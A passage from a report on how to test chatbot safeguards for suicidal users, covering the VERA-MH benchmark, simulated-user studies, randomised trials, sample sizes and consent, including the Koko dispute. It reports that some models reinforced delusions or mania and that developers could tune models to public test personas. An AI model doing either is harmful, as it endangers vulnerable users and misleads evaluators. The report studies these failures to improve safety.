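An alert to a friend can also bring police to the user's door, because OpenAI's guidance for contacts is to call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. But a friend can often make that decision better than a company, because they may know that the user lives ten minutes away, that a flatmate is at home, or that seeing police would terrify the user. OpenAI also suggests that contacts can ask a helpline what to do, which gives an anxious friend an option besides doing nothing or calling the police.

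A company should call emergency services only when a trained reviewer believes that someone's life is in immediate danger and nobody closer can get there. If a mobile crisis team can arrive quickly enough, the company should ask for that team before asking for the police.

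## How to test warnings and their replacements

Companies have little evidence for choosing between showing a phone number, alerting a friend and calling emergency services, because most of their data covers only what the product did.

### From a safeguard that fires to less harm

A safeguard can succeed at six levels, which form a kind of ladder.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can still go wrong |
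|---|---|---|
| The safeguard fired | Product logs | The user doesn't look at it |
| The user noticed it | Eye tracking, or asking afterwards | They think it's meant for other people |
| The user clicked | Product logs | They give up, or nobody answers |
| The user reached help | Crisis service records | The conversation goes badly |
| The user felt less distress | Ratings before and after | The relief wears off |
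| The user came to less harm | Follow-up interviews, hospital and death records | Without a comparison group, something else may explain it |

Success at one step makes the next possible but does not guarantee it. Models often fail before the user has to do anything. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service.

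A gain at one level can also fail to produce a gain at the next. In the Dutch helpline trial, people shown the tailored message said they were more likely to get in touch, but they clicked no more often. A gain at a low level could even cause a loss at a higher one. If a brighter button doubled the number of people contacting a crisis line that had no extra staff, the queue would grow and some callers might hang up.

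Click counts don't measure whether a behavioural safeguard such as a refusal has worked, so it is hard to compare a refusal with a hotline message except by how much harm follows each.

Ideally, researchers would measure harm in every test, but serious harm is rare and companies seldom hear about it. Researchers therefore also need easier methods, most of which measure the lower levels.

### How VERA-MH works

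The least realistic tests use people only to grade the results. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to suicidal users. Spring Health, a US company that sells mental health care to employers, co-led its development. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

In the first step, a language model plays a user and talks to the chatbot. It follows one of 100 personas, which specify details such as age, money worries, isolation, recent troubles and how openly the person talks about suicide. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend running each persona twice, for a total of 200 conversations of up to 30 turns each. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely.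 The developers told them to write more like the persona and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful, and many then left in apparent frustration.

In the second step, another model judges whether the chatbot:

- detected signs of risk
- asked about them directly
- guided the user towards human care
- was supportive
- kept within the limits of what an AI should do

The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. On each of the five points, the first failure it finds sets the rating, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure on that point. Developers can therefore see which behaviour lowered the rating.

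The last step is to add up the ratings in a grid of five points by four ratings (the fourth is "not relevant"). Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and estimated that testing one company's model costs about $220.

### What clinicians made of 90 conversations

An automated judge is only useful if it agrees with experts. Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with 10 personas in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Of their 1,350 ratings, 31% were "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm". The rest were "not relevant".

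The chatbots were much better at noticing risk than at asking about it. They missed a sign of risk in only 1.5% of the ratings for detection, but in 53% of the ratings for confirming risk, they failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment. In 15% of the ratings for human care, they failed to name a valid 24-hour crisis service. All three models are now old, so these figures are more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for estimating how common they are today.

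Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with their majority view was 0.81, so it was a reasonable substitute for them as the judge.

The four judge models tested were less good at the most important task, catching potentially harmful cases. They caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially harmful. When two clinicians disagreed, their ratings were most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because the answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

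Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did everyone who wrote the study, and the clinicians may have agreed partly because they had the same training. Some of the criteria are also debatable. A chatbot loses marks if it never reminds the user that it is an AI, although Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could do harm in an emotional conversation. Nobody has properly tested the effect of these reminders, so the score is partly a guess about what helps.

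### What simulated users can't show

A test with a simulated user can't show that a real user would act. If the model playing the user writes "OK, I'll call them now", it has produced a plausible reply, but nobody has made a call. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results carry over to real users or their outcomes.

The simulations are also only moderately lifelike. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. How openly a user talked about suicide matched the persona's instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. The users were too open about as often as they were too guarded, so this mismatch doesn't obviously make the chatbots look better than they are. But it makes the test a poor guide to how chatbots treat guarded users, whom safeguards are most likely to miss.

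One way to improve simulations is to base them on how people really use chatbots. For Transluce's study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations, OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about their users' mental health chats. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the labs scanned a week of conversations and sent Transluce patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its 157 simulated users more realistic.

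Unlike studies of real people, simulations can put the same user through the same crisis with every model. Transluce tested 77 model variants this way. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. This is strong evidence that the models' behaviour has improved, but it does not show how many people are better off.

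VERA-MH is also limited for comparing warnings with their replacements because it scores only the text the model writes, not pop-ups, timers or transfers to a human. A chatbot that connected the user to a counsellor within 20 seconds could score worse than one that wrote a thoughtful paragraph about 988.

Testing the whole product would avoid this problem, but it may change the results less than companies hope. Transluce, which had special access to study consumer apps, found that models were not generally safer there than through the programming interface, apart from banners with crisis resources. But Cantor and colleagues had found far fewer direct answers to dangerous questions on consumer websites. Both findings could be right, since Cantor and colleagues measured one narrow behaviour and Transluce measured 14.

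Companies can also tune a product to a test. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, Spring Health's chief product officer, reports that the company's AI first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, then 82 after changes suggested by the results. The main change gave users more support in the seconds between the detection of a risk and the handoff to a clinician, which sounds like a real improvement. But Spring Health helped write the test, took it and announced its own score. Belli and colleagues warn that, without independent checks, developers could tune a model to the personas, which are fixed and public, or report only their best results. An independent tester could keep a second set of personas secret.

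Most of these tests also concentrate on emergencies, so they barely penalise a chatbot that treats every conversation as one. Ninety of VERA-MH's 100 personas are at some risk of suicide, whereas about one in 670 ChatGPT users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers ordinary conversations about topics such as stress and relationships. Such a benchmark could show whether a chatbot answers a complaint about a bad week with a hotline number.

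Chatbots also commonly struggle with subtle risk. The company mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide designed by 50 clinicians, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to December 2025 and found that chatbots were good at empathy but performed worst when the risk was ambiguous or moderate, and often took several turns to suggest human help. None of them volunteered advice to put dangerous items out of reach, although means restriction has some of the best evidence in suicide prevention.

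Kelly and colleagues found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited chatbots' replies. They call for studies that follow real people to see how these replies affect them.

### Testing a design on people under pressure

Usability tests show whether people can operate a safeguard. The *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* is a step toward such testing. Three clinical psychologists scored six apps on criteria such as how many taps it takes to reach help and whether the crisis page works offline. They found crisis resources hidden behind chat screens, and several apps sent users to outside websites with broken or inaccessible links. But the psychologists were calm and knew what they were looking for, and the framework isn't meant to measure whether the help works.

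A harder test would put ordinary volunteers, who need not be suicidal, under strain. Researchers could ask them to connect to a practice crisis line within 60 seconds, either while remembering a seven-digit number or at the end of a night shift. They would record how long the volunteers took, what mistakes they made and how many gave up.

Such tests can be small. If a button confuses one person in five, a test with 10 people has an 89% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A problem that affects one person in 100 would show up in only about 10% of tests that size.

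Remembering digits simulates despair poorly, because it takes up memory and attention but doesn't make anyone believe that help is pointless. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If healthy people under mild pressure can't find the button, people in crisis will probably struggle too, but a design that healthy people find easy could still fail in a crisis.

### Asking people who have survived a crisis

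Interviews can uncover reasons that a usability test misses. Before the Dutch trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues asked people taking the helpline's self-test why they didn't want to talk to a counsellor. Among 1,083 usable answers from people with severe suicidal thoughts, the most common reason was that a conversation wouldn't help (259 people). In the trial, participants chose from a short list of reasons, and the most common was that their problems weren't serious enough. These were different groups of people, but the contrast suggests that answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

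People who have been through a crisis can also help decide what counts as a good result. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, consulted people with experience of suicide and self-harm before a workshop in March 2026. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report hearing that emergency interventions can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Designers who hadn't heard this might assume that involving the police faster is always better.

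Interviews are most useful for deciding what to build and which harms to look for. They can't show how well a design works, because what someone recalls months later may differ from what they would have done at the time.

### Randomised trials inside a product

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a safeguard changes what real users do. The software randomly assigns each eligible user to one version. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average, even in unmeasured ways, so a large difference in their behaviour probably comes from the safeguard.

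The company should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one version of the safeguard. Otherwise the same person might get a hotline number on Monday and a hand-off on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which one led to a call on Wednesday.

Trials also have limits. They show what happened but seldom why, and the result may not hold for another product or a later model. They miss anything that happens outside the product unless researchers arrange to track it. The Dutch trial, for example, couldn't count later calls.

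Some safeguards, such as a new arrangement with a country's mobile crisis teams, are hard to give to one user and withhold from another. A company can instead stagger the rollout by region. If it operates in 12 regions, it could add three each month in random order, then compare regions that have the safeguard with those still waiting in the same month. Every region eventually gets the safeguard, which also makes the trial easier to defend.

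The company has to choose the order of the regions at random. If it started with those that had the best crisis services, it might credit the safeguard with the effects of those services. Comparing results before and after the change isn't enough either, because exams, news stories and new versions of the model can also change how people talk to a chatbot. Twelve regions are a small sample even if they contain millions of users, because everyone in a region relies on the same crisis services.

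### How many people a trial needs

A trial that is too small will probably miss a real benefit. For two equal groups, the number of people required in each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the safeguard makes none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the safeguard works as well as assumed).

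If a safeguard raises the share of users who contact a helpline from 35% to 40%, the part in square brackets is 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.4675. Dividing by 0.05² gives 187, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,470 people per group. The table repeats the calculation for two rarer outcomes, using assumed rates.

| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
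| Contacts a helpline | 35% | 40% | 1,470 |
| Attempts suicide | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Dies by suicide | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |

The last two trials would both have about 350 events in one group and 280 in the other. For rare outcomes, the number of events matters more than the number of people, so a trial that measures deaths has to be very large to include enough of them.

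Smaller effects need much larger trials. Halving the improvement in helpline contact, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, raises the number of people needed in each group from 1,470 to about 5,800. Van der Burgt and colleagues planned for 775 people in total because they expected an effect as large as Koko's, about 10 points. They got 772 complete results, although 37% of participants dropped out instead of the expected 10% or so. Even at its planned size, the trial was too small to reliably detect a 5-point difference.

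### What one company can find out

Suppose a company has a million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if these were 1,500 different people every week and all of them took part, recruiting enough users would take two weeks for the trial measuring helpline contact, 47 weeks for the trial measuring suicide attempts, and about 90 years for the trial measuring deaths.

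OpenAI has far more users, including 1.35 million such people a week. If they were different people each week, it would have enough for the trial of deaths in little over five weeks, but many are probably the same people from one week to the next. OpenAI also doesn't normally learn that a user has died. To count deaths, it would have to match users' identities with death records in many countries, which plenty of users would understandably refuse.

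A trial that measured suicide attempts would be more realistic for a company of OpenAI's size, though still a big undertaking. If one in ten people agreed to take part and half of those answered a follow-up some months later, OpenAI would have to invite 1.4 million people to get 70,000 answers. Those who answered might also differ from those who didn't, and people who had died could not answer.

No single company is likely to show that its crisis message saves lives, and it would be unreasonable to require such proof before allowing any change. A medium-sized company can reasonably test whether more people reach help and perhaps whether they feel better the next day. To judge whether those outcomes save lives, it could use research on crisis care, such as the trials of safety planning and follow-up calls. This is risky because people who tap a button in a chatbot may differ from those who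 took part in a hospital study.

Several companies could run a better trial together, but they would need to test the same safeguard, define an attempt in the same way and let an independent group hold the data. If a joint trial proved too difficult, they could run separate trials with the same measures and pool the results. Saltz and Leibowicz report that AI labs currently develop their solutions largely in isolation, partly because of legal sensitivity and competition. The lawsuits described earlier are likely to make companies more cautious, since a trial that finds a safeguard doesn't work could become evidence against the company that ran it.

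### Watching what happens after release

Even a good trial is weak evidence of how a safeguard will work after the next model update. Monitoring can catch rare failures, broken links, growing queues and changes in how the model responds. For a hand-off, a company should at least track how many people reach a counsellor, how long they wait, how many give up and how often the system connects someone who isn't in crisis.

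It is hard to tell from monitoring why a number changed. If the system flags a fifth fewer users, there may be fewer crises, the detector may have got worse, or users may have learned to keep quiet about them. California's annual count of referrals will have the same problem.

A company can partly solve this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for a few weeks, which turns an ordinary release into a small trial. Doing so is reasonable only while nobody knows which version is safer.

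### Consent from someone in crisis

Trials with suicidal people need consent, but a consent form can fail in a crisis for the same reasons as a warning, and it also delays help.

Many people with suicidal thoughts can still consent. In the Dutch trial, participants read an information letter and agreed before they started, and a medical ethics committee reviewed the plan. The researchers collected no names or internet addresses. But people who take a self-test are probably calmer than someone who has just told a chatbot that they want to die tonight.

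People in crisis may be unable to read a consent form, so a company could ask all adults at sign-up whether they would take part in studies of how to help people in distress. It should explain what the studies compare, what data they use and how to withdraw. Volunteers then wouldn't have to read anything during a crisis, though they should still be able to leave the study with one tap. Volunteers may trust the company more than other users do and so accept help more readily, which could make the help look more effective than it would be for everyone.

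Ethics boards in the US can waive consent for low-risk research that would be impractical without the waiver. A comparison of two wordings of the same hotline message might qualify, but an experiment that alerts someone's relatives should not, because a mistake could do lasting damage.

Everyone in the comparison group should get the best care that is already standard. In a trial of crisis messages, that means at least a working number for a local crisis line and a chatbot that stays in the conversation and gives no harmful information. Withholding the number to test its effect would be indefensible.

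Researchers also have to decide in advance when to stop the trial. An independent committee should review the results during the trial, but each additional check raises the chance of a false positive. If the committee checks five times and applies the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference where none exists. Trials therefore use stricter thresholds for early checks. It makes sense to require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A death should always prompt a review, but a single death doesn't show that the safeguard contributed to it.

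### The dispute over Koko

The argument about consent became public because of a trial by Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, which Koko ran in August and September 2022. Koko's software searched platforms such as Tumblr for more than a thousand words and phrases suggesting distress, and directed people who used them to its chatbot. Half of those aged 18 to 25 who seemed to be at risk got a crisis hotline number. The other half got a one-minute programme that ended with a short safety plan and also told them how to reach a hotline. The 374 participants consented only by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service.

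Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it "completely, horribly unethical" to try unproven methods on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the study did nothing to protect people who felt worse afterwards, and that its follow-up ended after ten minutes. Perakslis also worried that someone could identify users from the data.

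Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, replied that an extra consent step would have driven many people away from the help on offer. He added that platforms normally show a number and never check what happens next. Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who worked on the study, said the university's ethics board had ruled that the study was not human subjects research, because the university's team only analysed anonymised data that Koko had collected.

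John Draper, a former director of the national Lifeline, wanted researchers to keep checking on people, with their consent, until they got help, but he found it reassuring that participants felt more hopeful afterwards.

Schleider's answer covers whether the university followed its rules, but not whether anyone independent had considered the risks to the people in the study. Apparently nobody had, which seems a more serious problem than the experiment itself. Both groups got a hotline number, so nobody got less than platforms usually offer. Koko could also have given the new programme to everyone without testing it. That would probably have caused much less outrage, but it would have exposed more people to something unproven, and nobody would have learned whether it helped.

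Morris was right that a long consent form in the middle of a crisis can do harm. That is a reason to ask for consent earlier and have an independent board review the whole study, rather than rely on terms of service that hardly anyone reads. Koko would have found it difficult to ask earlier because its users arrived from other platforms as strangers. AI companies have less of an excuse because many of their users have had accounts for years.

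### A trial of a hotline message against a hand-off

The table sketches a trial that a large AI company could run with a crisis service.

| Part of the trial | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who agreed in advance to take part and who answer yes when the chatbot asks whether they are thinking about suicide |
| Message group | A short reply with phone and text numbers for a local crisis service and a reason to use them |
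| Hand-off group | The same reply, plus a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor in the same window |
| Care for both groups | The chatbot keeps talking and gives no harmful detail. Anyone who hasn't reached a counsellor after 15 minutes gets the button. If an attempt is under way, the company's emergency procedure starts immediately |
| Primary outcome | An exchange with a counsellor within 15 minutes |
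| Other outcomes | Contact with any other person, distress the next day, and attempts over six months |
| Harms tracked | Attempts, deaths, unwanted police visits, long waits, and users who leave or stop mentioning suicide |

The 15-minute limit suits crises that move quickly, and it means that nobody in the message group has to manage for long with only a phone number. But it also means that the trial can't compare the long-term effects of the two approaches, because most people in both groups will soon have had the same offer. The trial would be too small to detect a difference in deaths anyway.

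The researchers have to count contacts with the crisis service equally well in both groups. A hand-off leaves a record automatically, but the researchers may miss a call that someone makes from their own phone. Participants could therefore give their phone number when they join, and the service could tell the researchers only whether anyone had contacted it from that number. The researchers should also ask all participants the next day whether they contacted the service, in case they used a different phone.

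A trial of this size would not show whether offering the button more widely could make other callers wait much longer for a counsellor. If the company later offered it to 1.35 million people a week and 40% used it, counsellors would have 540,000 more conversations every week. The company would have to expand the service in stages and help pay for the counsellors.

To show that the message is enough, researchers should set a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable shortfall in the percentage of people who reach a counsellor. A finding of "no significant difference" is not sufficient, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the message passes if the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger shortfall. If the two approaches work equally well, showing this takes up to about 4,400 people per group. This margin accepts that up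 to three fewer people in every hundred might reach a counsellor. Setting it is therefore a moral choice as well as a statistical one, and people who have survived a crisis should help to make it.

The message should also lead to no more harm than the hand-off, and it should pass among people who say they might act that day, because a good average could hide a failure among the people in most danger. Testing this group separately requires about 4,400 more of them in each arm, or a wider margin.

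Finally, the message has to meet a minimum success rate, however it compares with the hand-off. For example, the researchers could require at least half of the message group to reach a counsellor within the 15 minutes. If only 10% of each group did so, the message would work as well as the hand-off, but both would help too few people.
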